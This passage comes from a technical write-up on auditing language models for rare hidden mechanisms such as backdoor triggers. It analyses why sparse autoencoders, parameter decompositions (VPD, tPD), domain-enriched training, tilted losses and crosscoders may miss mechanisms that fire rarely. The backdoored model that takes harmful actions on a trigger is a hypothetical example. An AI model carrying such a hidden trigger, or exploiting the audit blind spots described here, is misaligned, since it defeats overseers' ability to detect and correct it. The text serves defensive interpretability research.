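| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with a decoder close to its random start also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. It affected cross-entropy and KL divergence about as much as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design did. A good average downstream loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

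These results are consistent with training having a real effect. A decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to it. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the decoder had considerable room to learn. The encoder was also free to learn in both decoder tests, and it determines when latents fire, which the probing and interpretability scores measure. With the decoder or encoder fully fixed, the SAEs explained far less variance. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at probing in only 21 and at causal editing in only 20.

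The interpretability test excluded latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, so it provides no evidence about them. An auditor who tests a dictionary on rare inputs should run the same test on partly random dictionaries. If the partly random dictionaries score as well as the trained one, the trained dictionary's score is not evidence that it has a latent for the rare mechanism.

### Weighting by consequence

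One response to averaging is to give some output changes more weight than others. If *w*(*x*) is the seriousness of an error on input *x*, the weighted downstream loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(x)\right]$$

and omitting a mechanism costs about *p·w·D*. In the example above, a weight of 1,000 on inputs with the trigger would raise that mechanism's cost to 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the cost of omitting the formatting mechanism. The same weights could also go into the training objective.

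Deshpande tested a related form of weighting, in which the designer declares in advance which properties the SAE should preserve. On artificial data, this reduced the distortion of predictions about a group of weak features by 25%, with no observed loss of reconstruction quality. The benefit extended to new combinations of the declared features, but Deshpande did not test undeclared features.

This method needs very large weights for rare features. In a simplified linear version of the problem, Deshpande derives the value of preserving each direction. For a feature at right angles to the others, with weight ω, the formula becomes

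$$\omega\left(\frac{p\,a^2}{p\,a^2+\rho}\right)^2$$

where ρ is a constant that limits how strongly the linear predictor can respond. When *p·a*² is much smaller than ρ, the value is proportional to *p*², so a feature ten times rarer needs a hundred times the weight. Weighting the downstream loss directly requires only ten times the weight.

#### Weighting outcomes instead of mechanisms

KL divergence alone is a poor guide to how serious a change in outputs is. Suppose a trigger gives a model a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, and the reconstruction reduces this to 0.001%. The KL divergence is about 0.06 nats. If the reconstruction instead changes the probability of one of two equivalent spellings from 99% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 nats, over ten times as much. Measuring the change in the probability of the harmful action directly would avoid this problem. An auditor who does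 not know the trigger can assign weights to outcomes, such as deleting files or revealing a password.

It also helps to examine the tokens with the largest changes, not only the average. The running example's missing feature barely raised the reconstruction error on the token where it was active, but if omitting it caused a KL divergence of 10 nats, that token would stand out clearly. A random sample of 300 million tokens has a 95% chance of including at least one such token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and an SAE with a million latents, checking them all would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, several thousand times fewer than the earlier estimate for training an SAE large enough to include the feature.

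The list may still be long. If ordinary reconstruction failures caused changes this large on one token in a million, the sample would contain about 300 such changes and only about three occurrences of the feature.

#### When the consequence is unknown

Weights on outcomes cover only the harms that the auditor thought to list. They can miss an action that looks harmless but causes damage many steps later. If nobody has found a mechanism, the auditor does not know which inputs activate it or what it does, and so has no basis for choosing *w* or estimating *D*.

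A cautious auditor could assign every unknown mechanism the same maximum consequence. With equal weights, these mechanisms differ only in how often they fire, so the auditor needs to know how rare a mechanism can be before the decomposition misses it, whatever its effect.

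## Decomposing weights instead of activations

An SAE learns from the activations in its training sample, so it cannot represent a mechanism that never ran there, even though the weights that implement the mechanism are in the model. Parameter decomposition splits the weights directly and requires the parts to add up to the original matrices. The published methods only partly avoid the problem of rarity, because they account for nearly all the weights but still rely on data to decide how to divide them.

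### From APD to VPD

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), learned components that each spanned all of a model's weights, so each took as much memory as the whole model. The researcher also had to fix in advance how many components would be active on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which needs less memory. It uses rank-one subcomponents and learns how many each input needs. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks with only small errors, including a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. These tests did not examine how recovery depends on firing rate.

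SPD tests its subcomponents by removing random combinations of those it marks as unneeded. After training on a language model, removing some of these combinations still made the output worse than random guessing. VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their 67-million-parameter model in 2026, searches for such combinations during training and penalises them.

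### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Here subcomponent *c* reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$, and Δ is the remainder.

A separate causal-importance network estimates each subcomponent's importance $g_c$ on each token from the model's activations. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

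If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output should not change. The importance of Δ is fixed at 0, so training can remove any part of it on any token.

With the published coefficients, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

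- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original outputs and the masked model's outputs, with each $r_c$ drawn at random.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same average, but with $r_c$ adjusted by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ is the average over tokens of $\sum_c g_c^{\,q}$, where *q* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. It keeps the number of important subcomponents small.
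- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ is the average of $\sum_c g_c^{\,q}\log_2(1+n_c)$, where $n_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,q}$ over the batch, roughly the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is important.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ is the sum of the squared entries of Δ over all matrices, divided by the number of decomposed weights, about 28 million.

The masks rule out a trivial solution. Without them, a decomposition could contain one component for each training input and use only that component on that input. It would reproduce every output without showing how the model works. Under VPD, random or adversarial masks also turn on the components for other inputs, which ruins the output.

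The frequency penalty addresses a different failure, in which one subcomponent serves two unrelated mechanisms. A subcomponent that is important on half of all tokens receives a larger penalty than two subcomponents combined that are each important on a quarter.

### Which terms depend on firing rate

The table shows how much the running example, a mechanism with a firing rate *p* of 10⁻⁸, contributes to each weighted term. We assume that the mechanism uses one rank-one piece of a weight matrix, that the squares of the piece's entries sum to 1, and that removing the piece changes the output by *D* = 10 nats when the mechanism fires. For simplicity, we also assume that partial removal does as much damage as full removal.

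| Term | When the cost arises | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Masks remove the mechanism where it matters | ½*pD* | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Masks remove the mechanism where it matters | ½*pD* | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Importance penalty | A subcomponent for it counts as important | 2 × 10⁻⁴ *p* | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Frequency penalty | A subcomponent for it counts as important | 10⁻⁴ *p* | 10⁻¹² |
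| Size of Δ | Its weights stay in Δ | 10⁷ / (28 million) | 0.35 |

The first four terms are proportional to *p*, so *p* cancels when they are weighed against one another, as it did for the SAE's sparsity penalty. Marking the subcomponent as important lowers the loss whenever removing it would do more than about 0.0003 nats of damage per firing, however rarely it fires. The frequency penalty slightly favours rare subcomponents. Per firing, it is about eight times higher for a subcomponent that is important on 1% of tokens than for one that is important once in a batch.

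The adversarial term searches for the worst ablation, but it still averages over tokens. In training, the values of $r_c$ carry over from batch to batch, and gradient ascent updates them twice before the loss is computed. By my calculation from the published settings, these updates can move each value by only about 0.1 in response to a rare token. In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same values to every sequence in a batch, so that the search finds systematic flaws and cannot exploit noise on individual inputs. This also makes the search insensitive to a flaw that appears on a single rare input.

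The penalty on Δ does not depend on *p*. Leaving the example's weights in Δ adds 0.35 to the loss whether the mechanism fires on every token or never. That is 3.5 million times the combined reconstruction loss from removing the mechanism. In the published training run, this penalty made up about 24.0 of the final loss of 24.6. Training therefore strongly favors moving even a very rare mechanism's weights out of Δ and into the subcomponents.

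The incentive to give the mechanism its own subcomponent is much weaker. If its weights were spread over 1,000 subcomponents, all of them would have to count as important when it fired. Concentrating the weights in one subcomponent would reduce the loss by at least 0.3 per firing, but only 3 × 10⁻⁹ on average. If the mechanism shared a subcomponent with something that is important on 1% of tokens, separating the two would reduce the frequency penalty by about 9 × 10⁻¹².

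Some of the mechanism may also stay in Δ. The final value of $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ implies that the squared entries of Δ summed to about 68 across the model, enough for many pieces as large as the one in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues advise raising the coefficient on Δ until removing Δ makes a negligible difference to the outputs. That test averages over typical text, so its result again depends on how often a mechanism fires.

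### A mechanism that never fires in training

Now suppose that the mechanism uses a piece $u v^\top$ of a weight matrix, and that no training activation has any component along *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to each subcomponent's reading direction, so that $V_c$ becomes $V_c + t_c v$, changes nothing that the subcomponent does on the training data. The outputs stay the same under every mask. The importance values also stay the same, because the network that produces them sees only the model's own activations. Of the five terms, only the penalty on Δ can change, and the multiples remove the piece from Δ whenever

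$$\sum_c t_c\,U_c = u$$

This gives one equation for each output dimension and one unknown for each subcomponent. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the output matrix of each MLP layer has 768 output dimensions and 3,584 subcomponents. If the equations have a solution, they have a family of solutions with at least 2,816 free dimensions, all with exactly the same loss. The subcomponents must together account for all the weights, but the loss does not determine how the weights are divided among them.

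Gradient descent will still reach one of these solutions. The penalty on Δ moves each $V_c$ along *v* in proportion to the overlap between $U_c$ and *u*. VPD starts from random vectors and trains on this penalty alone for the first 400 steps, so it would probably spread the mechanism over many subcomponents. Some of these would later take on common roles, and their labels would describe only those roles. No paper has tested this prediction in a language model.

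A toy experiment supports the first part of the argument. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) ran SPD on a network that compresses five features into two dimensions. They used inputs that contained only the second feature, so the other four were like mechanisms that never fire. The decomposition captured the second feature's weights correctly, but its weights for the other four were arbitrary, and many subcomponents that were never active held non-zero weights for them.

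The derivation is idealised, because superposition makes directions overlap in real models. Ordinary activations will usually have a small component along *v*, and a mechanism may be inactive only because a later neuron is off. Typical text then constrains the weight decomposition to some extent, but nobody has measured whether this is enough to isolate a mechanism.

The causal-importance network could also miss a rare mechanism. In the published run it was a transformer with, by my count, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analysed. It learns which subcomponents matter from the training inputs, so it has to extrapolate when it sees an unfamiliar trigger. It could give an importance of 0 to every subcomponent that carries the mechanism, which would leave the mechanism out of the explanation. An auditor who has the input can check for this by running the model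 with only the subcomponents the network rated important. If the output differs greatly from the original model's, the explanation is incomplete.

#### Invented mechanisms

Unused weights can also produce false discoveries. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. Training could write new computation into subcomponents that the model did not otherwise use on those sentences. Often it kept more subcomponents active in the last layer so that the other layers could be very sparse. The resulting decomposition reproduced the right words with fewer active subcomponents, but did not describe the original model.

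Christensen and Smith reduced the problem by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so the other parts of an invented circuit would not always be present. They then found 96 active subcomponents, and removing the directions of a few selectively weakened one fact or the other. They note that larger datasets also limit invention, since a false mechanism would disrupt the model's outputs on other inputs. An auditor should therefore confirm any finding about a rare mechanism by editing the original weights.

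### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponent slots, leaving out the embeddings. They counted 9,972 subcomponents as alive, meaning their mean importance was above 10⁻⁶. On average, 205 subcomponents were active per token, about 2% of those alive. The original model had a cross-entropy of 2.71. This rose to 2.72 with all subcomponents on and Δ removed, and to 2.94 with only the important subcomponents on.

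#### Spare slots

In another test, they trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of slots. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders they compared it with, sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all their extra latents.

This is an advantage over SAEs. If slots are not scarce, a rare mechanism does not have to compete with thousands of common features for a slot, and the requirement of about 1/*p* alive latents need not apply. But the result doesn't show that VPD found every mechanism, because the test excludes anything that fires less than once in a million tokens. It also comes from a small model, which may contain few very rare mechanisms.

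Even a perfect subcomponent for the running example would have a mean importance of at most 10⁻⁸, so it would count as dead. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that fired most often, because the rest had too few examples to label reliably. An auditor should keep the other 28,940 or so and record any input that makes one of them important. Most of these events will probably be noise. Bushnaq and colleagues report a sharp gap in mean importance between alive and dead subcomponents, and found that very small importance values were often meaningless.

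#### Training data

VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model, drawn from the same dataset. A mechanism with *p* = 10⁻⁸ would matter about 520 times in the model's training and 130 times in VPD's. VPD also trains on outputs, so its data and loss are closer to the model's own than those of a typical SAE, which should help it find whatever the model learned. But the 130 occurrences would fall in about one update in 3,000, and no published experiment shows whether that is enough for VPD to find the mechanism.

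#### Robustness to adversarial ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition with increasingly thorough searches for harmful combinations of removals:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with 160 steps, removing only "unimportant" subcomponents did more damage than replacing the model's predictions with uniform guesses would.

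Bushnaq and colleagues think that a better decomposition could be much more robust, but they don't aim for complete robustness. A network in superposition contains many inactive circuits whose small effects normally cancel out, and an unrestricted search could remove only those that push the output in one direction, leaving the others uncancelled. They also suggest that a failure confined to a few inputs may matter little in practice. That standard is reasonable for explaining or editing ordinary behaviour, but not for auditing behaviour on a few unusual inputs.

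#### Agreement between seeds

VPD's subcomponents also varied considerably between random seeds. The average best-match cosine was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions and 0.28 for complete rank-one matrices, which scored 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained to reconstruct each layer's activations reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally faithful decompositions may exist. They did not break the results down by firing rate, so the figures do not show whether rare subcomponents agree less between seeds, as rare SAE latents do.

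### Other ways of analysing weights

Attempts to apply parameter decomposition to larger models have made it depend more on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested VPD on single matrices from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, asking a language model to pick out the one text in five that did not activate a given subcomponent. VPD scored 0.20 and 0.22, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 0.62 and 0.57.

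ASPD ties each subcomponent to a feature in the activations and trains it to reproduce the matrix's output on typical data. It also drops the requirement that the subcomponents sum to the original weights. These changes improve interpretability but make rare mechanisms easier to miss. As in an SAE, omitting a mechanism adds *p* times the squared length of what it writes to the loss, and no remaining term covers weights that are never used on the data.

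An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can instead examine how the weights changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes earlier work on the language model BERT that scored each word by how far its embedding had moved, adjusted for the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. The calculation doesn't need a sample containing the trigger. Another method, which finds the main directions of change in the weights, flagged 56–100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives, but it can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

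Bushnaq and colleagues propose applying VPD to the weight changes from fine-tuning, though they have not tried it. This would exclude most of the model's common mechanisms, but how VPD divides the remaining weights would still depend on inputs that use them.

### Targeted parameter decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), explains only the mechanisms that matter on a chosen set of inputs. It trains simultaneously on target data and on non-target data from the model's ordinary training distribution.

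On target data, gradient ascent searches for the most damaging way to remove Δ and the unimportant subcomponents, so the important subcomponents must reproduce the output on their own. On non-target data, Δ is always fully on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both kinds of data, but not to Δ. Training therefore moves any mechanism that matters only on non-target data into Δ, and tends to keep the remaining subcomponents from responding where they aren't needed.

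Unlike VPD, tPD does not penalise the size of Δ. Every loss term that affects how it divides the model's mechanisms is an average over one of the two streams, and mechanisms outside the target data end up in Δ by design. But how much removing a mechanism raises the loss now depends on its firing rate in the target data. If the running example fired on 1% of target tokens, removing it would raise the loss a million times more than on typical text. This follows from the definition of the loss, but Vigouroux and Sharkey did not test it on a rare mechanism. The examples below are all toy features or common patterns in code.

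#### Toy model

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tested the method on the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, targeting three of its 100 input features. The method recovered exactly three mechanisms in the network's first matrix, and they did not activate on other inputs. It worked with as few as five slots per matrix and converged in about 500 steps, whereas a full decomposition needs at least 100 slots and took about 2,500 steps.

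#### CSS code

They then targeted CSS, the code that styles web pages, in the same language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. The run took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. On average, 90 subcomponents were important per token, and the divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45.

A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by at least 2 on every other language tested. Some subcomponents were very specific. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it made predictions worse on CSS without changing them on other languages.

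#### Two lines of Python

The narrowest target consisted of two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". In the four-layer model, tPD found 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 closely matched subcomponents from separate runs on the individual prompts, with 18 matching only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run and 32 both.

The same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. Much of the difference arises because tPD can merge two subcomponents of a matrix if they always fire together at constant strengths in the target data. An auditor who targets a single trigger phrase may therefore find one subcomponent that mixes the backdoor with ordinary processing of the phrase. Adding similar phrases that do not trigger the behaviour should help to separate the two, although no paper has tested this on a backdoor.

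In a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, tPD found 248 subcomponents for the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt suppressed that prompt's completion and had almost no effect on the model's output for other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np". Training did not optimise for this result, so it is good evidence that the method had found the connections the model uses. A decomposition trained on the two prompts alone also reproduced their completions, but removing any of its subcomponents disrupted the model's output for unrelated text.

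The check for side effects covered just over 100,000 tokens of general text and, for individual subcomponents, used the 99th percentile of the divergence. It would almost certainly miss an effect that occurs on one token in a hundred million.

#### Redundant mechanisms

The most serious unsolved problem for an audit is that a model may implement one behaviour in several ways. If one mechanism is enough to reproduce the output, the importance penalty favours dropping the others. Full decompositions have the same weakness, but in tPD the dropped mechanisms end up in Δ, which the method doesn't decompose.

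Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden duplicates by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the active subcomponents. If removal does little harm in the full model but much more in the reduced one, something in Δ or among the inactive subcomponents is probably compensating for the loss in the full model.

They validated the test on a toy model trained to copy a number. Randomly switching off attention layers during training had forced two layers to learn the same task, and the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. The test found no sign of missing mechanisms for the two Python prompts, but gave preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had missed some. The test is informative for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because the full model must compensate almost completely and the reduced model must show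 a measurable effect.

A more direct check for a suspected backdoor is to remove all the subcomponents specific to it from the full model and run the trigger again. If the behaviour persists, the decomposition has missed part of the mechanism. Even if the behaviour disappears, a duplicate of the mechanism could still respond to a different trigger that was not in the target data.

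## Enriching the data when a domain is suspected

Targeted parameter decomposition raises a mechanism's firing rate by changing the data, and an auditor can do the same with an SAE. The auditor only needs to know a domain in which the mechanism might fire, such as virology or the source code of payment systems, and not the mechanism itself or its trigger. Adding data from that domain to the training mix makes everything specific to the domain more frequent.

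### How much enrichment helps

Suppose a mechanism fires at rate *q* in the target data and at rate *p* in typical data, and target data make up a fraction *m* of the mix. Its firing rate in the mix is

$$p_{\text{mix}} = mq + (1-m)p \approx mq$$

If the running example (*p* = 10⁻⁸) fires on one target token in 10,000, and target data make up 10% of the mix, its rate rises a thousandfold to 10⁻⁵. The required dictionary then shrinks from 100 million alive latents to 100,000 under the inverse-frequency rule, and the sample needed for 1,000 occurrences shrinks from 10¹¹ tokens to 10⁸. Both are thousandfold reductions, so together they cut the compute for training the SAE by a factor of a million.

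Enrichment also makes the domain's other features more common, but the estimate still holds. If the inverse-frequency rule holds separately for each kind of text, then (1 − *m*)/(*mq*) typical features and 1/*q* domain features fire at least as often in the mix as the mechanism. Together they need 1/(*mq*) latents, as the rule predicts.

| Rate in target data *q* | Target share *m* | Rate in the mix | Alive latents needed | Target tokens for 1,000 occurrences |
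|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1 billion |

The number of target tokens depends only on *q*. If reliable recovery takes 27,000 occurrences, as the random-seed evidence suggested it might, the first two rows need 270 million target tokens.

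The possible gain is larger for rarer domains. If a domain makes up a fraction *s* of typical text, *q* cannot exceed *p*/*s*. In the running example, a domain that makes up a tenth of typical text has a *q* of at most 10⁻⁷, so even data drawn entirely from that domain would raise the rate at most tenfold. For *q* to reach 10⁻⁴, the domain must make up no more than one token in 10,000. Collecting 10 million tokens from such a domain means searching at least 100 billion tokens of typical text.

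### Specialised SAEs

Muhamed and colleagues automate this search. They start with a small seed sample from the domain, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and fine-tune a general-purpose SAE on what they retrieve. They compared BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the seed, with dense retrieval, which compares vectors that represent each text's meaning. They also tried reranking the results by how closely each text's effect on the SAE's weights matched the seed's.

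The main experiment used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2B using the retrieved text. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, the model predicted physics text better than it did with an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web corpus. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, and reranking improved the results slightly. BM25 and repeated training on the seed itself both did much worse on physics questions written in a different format. An auditor should therefore test a specialised SAE on domain text that looks different from the seed.

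To check for rare concepts, the researchers listed the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most strongly, then counted how many of the domain's tokens appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without detecting the related concept. Fine-tuning also lasted only 1,000 updates, or about 4 million tokens, so a concept would have to appear once every 4,000 tokens to occur 1,000 times.

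A second experiment tested whether specialised latents were useful for editing a classifier. The classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Removing gender-related latents from a general SAE raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, from 24.4% to 76.0%. With SAEs specialised on text retrieved from five biographies, accuracy reached 88.5%. After the researchers retrained the classifier, the two kinds of SAE were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%. With general SAEs an eighth of the size, specialisation raised the worst group's accuracy from 48.6% to 78.8% without retraining the classifier. Specialisation can apparently make up for a small dictionary, but gender is a common feature of biographies, so the experiment does not test rare mechanisms.

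### Tilted risk

Fine-tuning on target data still minimises an average, so it favours whatever is common within the domain. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t\,\ell(x)}\right]$$

Here ℓ(*x*) is the ordinary SAE loss on one token, and *t* is the tilt. As *t* approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As *t* grows, it approaches the largest loss in the sample. In a batch of *B* tokens, token *i* influences the update in proportion to

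$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,t\,\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,t\,\ell_j}}$$

The weight depends on how badly the SAE reconstructs a token, which is not the same as how rare the token's features are. In the running example, missing the feature raises the error on its token from about 35 to 36, which multiplies the token's weight by 2.7 when *t* = 1. But a token with an error of 40 for an unrelated reason gets 55 times as much weight as the token with the rare feature, and a larger tilt increases that ratio.

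It is possible to bound how much tilting helps. Raising one token's loss by *a*² raises the batch's tilted loss by at most *a*², and by at least *w·a*², where *w* is the token's weight before the increase. The weights average 1/*B*, and the feature appears in about a fraction *Bp* of batches. If the rest of the error is unrelated to the feature, the average cost of omitting it therefore lies between

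$$p\,a^2 \quad\text{and}\quad B\,p\,a^2$$

The lower limit is the penalty under the ordinary loss. The tilted loss approaches the upper limit only if the tilt is large and the rare token is clearly the worst in its batch. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, the penalty in the running example is at most 4 × 10⁻⁵. Tilting cannot help in a batch without the feature, so it works best on data the auditor has already enriched.

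Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and 10⁹, which make training depend almost entirely on the worst example in each batch. In a tiny SAE with 64 latents, tilting reduced both the error on rare tokens and its variability, but slightly raised the average error. In the physics experiment, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens covered by the tilted SAEs' latents. However, they scaled each curve to the SAE's own total, so this does not show that the tilted SAEs covered a greater number of rare tokens. Tilted SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as untilted ones only within a narrow range of sparsity, around 85 to 100 active latents per token for physics.

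Tilting also produced some latents that responded to a broader range of text and others that specialised in rare concepts. The researchers suggest labelling the specialised latents and investigating any input that strongly activates them. An auditor who wants to know exactly what a mechanism does may still prefer an untilted SAE, because its latents gave finer control over individual concepts.

### SAEs confined to one field

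An auditor can also train a new SAE on target data alone, which corresponds to *m* = 100%. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents on two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad text. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance, and a linear function of the activations predicted less of their remaining error. If missing features lie mainly in the linearly predictable part of the error, as Engels and colleagues inferred, the medical SAEs were missing fewer of them.

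The latents also became more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the use of the enzyme catalase to identify bacteria. Examples from Gemma Scope on the same text included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

These results mostly concern features that are common within medicine. O'Neill and colleagues scored interpretability only for latents with at least 250 examples in 49 million tokens, or about one per 200,000 tokens. They drew these examples from their training collection, 94% of which came from one set of medical entrance exam questions. An SAE trained this way could work well on exam questions but miss a mechanism that fires on hospital records.

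### Training on the model's own text

If an auditor has little text from a domain, the model can generate some. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained each model's SAEs entirely on text the model generated when prompted with only the start-of-document token. They reasoned that outside text may contain material the model never learned to represent, which could produce spurious latents.

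The results were mixed. On the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, SAEs trained on generated text shared 29% of their latents between two seeds, compared with 13–22% for SAEs trained on instruction datasets. But in all five models where generated text was compared with web text, SAEs trained on generated text shared fewer latents between seeds than SAEs trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. SAEs trained on generated text did better in 12 of 18 classification tests. In five of seven models, they also had a smaller share of latents that fired on more than 10% of random token sequences.

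To enrich a suspected rare domain with generated text, an auditor would need to prompt the model with varied material from that domain. Unprompted generation roughly reproduces the mixture of text that the model learned, and can even narrow it. The 121 million tokens that Cho and colleagues generated with Gemma 2B contained 93% of the model's vocabulary, but only 0.4% of the vocabulary ever appeared as the first token. Responses to prompts from the suspected domain might also include behaviour that no outside text contains, although Cho and colleagues did not test this.

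### Comparing the model with a reference

Sometimes the auditor suspects a stage of training instead of a subject. If an earlier version of the model is available, model diffing can look for what changed between the two. One common tool is the crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of both models from a shared set of latents. Each latent has one activity but two directions, one for each model:

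$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

(The constant offsets are left out.) The relative length of the two directions indicates whether a latent is new:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added it.

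#### False positives from the sparsity penalty

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found that most latents that look new in the chat model when using the original type of crosscoder are not. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty applies to the length of each model's direction, so the minimum strength of λ/2 derived earlier applies to each model separately. With λ = 5, a feature with strength 10 in the chat model and 2 in the base model would have a base direction of length zero and look new. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one latent in the chat model and a different combination of latents in the base model.

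They tested for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly new latent, once rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 latents the crosscoder had marked as specific to the chat model failed this check. Replacing the penalty with a BatchTopK limit largely solved the problem.

Minder and colleagues then added the crosscoder's latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 78% of the gap in KL divergence from the chat model over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference. The data format also mattered, because 40% of the new latents fired mainly on the special tokens that structure a chat, which ordinary web text lacks.

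#### Reserving latents for differences

Crosscoders also tend to use their latents for what the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by reserving some latents exclusively for each model. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so stopping training early would miss the exclusive ones first.

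Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a latent in Qwen that controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In another pair of models, they found a mechanism they had not known about, for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. But most of the latents marked as exclusive to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, while latents for narrower topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then verifying each one by intervening on the model. They also had trouble applying it to a base model and its fine-tuned version, the comparison an auditor is most likely to want.

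Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for that comparison. They added a loss on the difference between the two models' activations,

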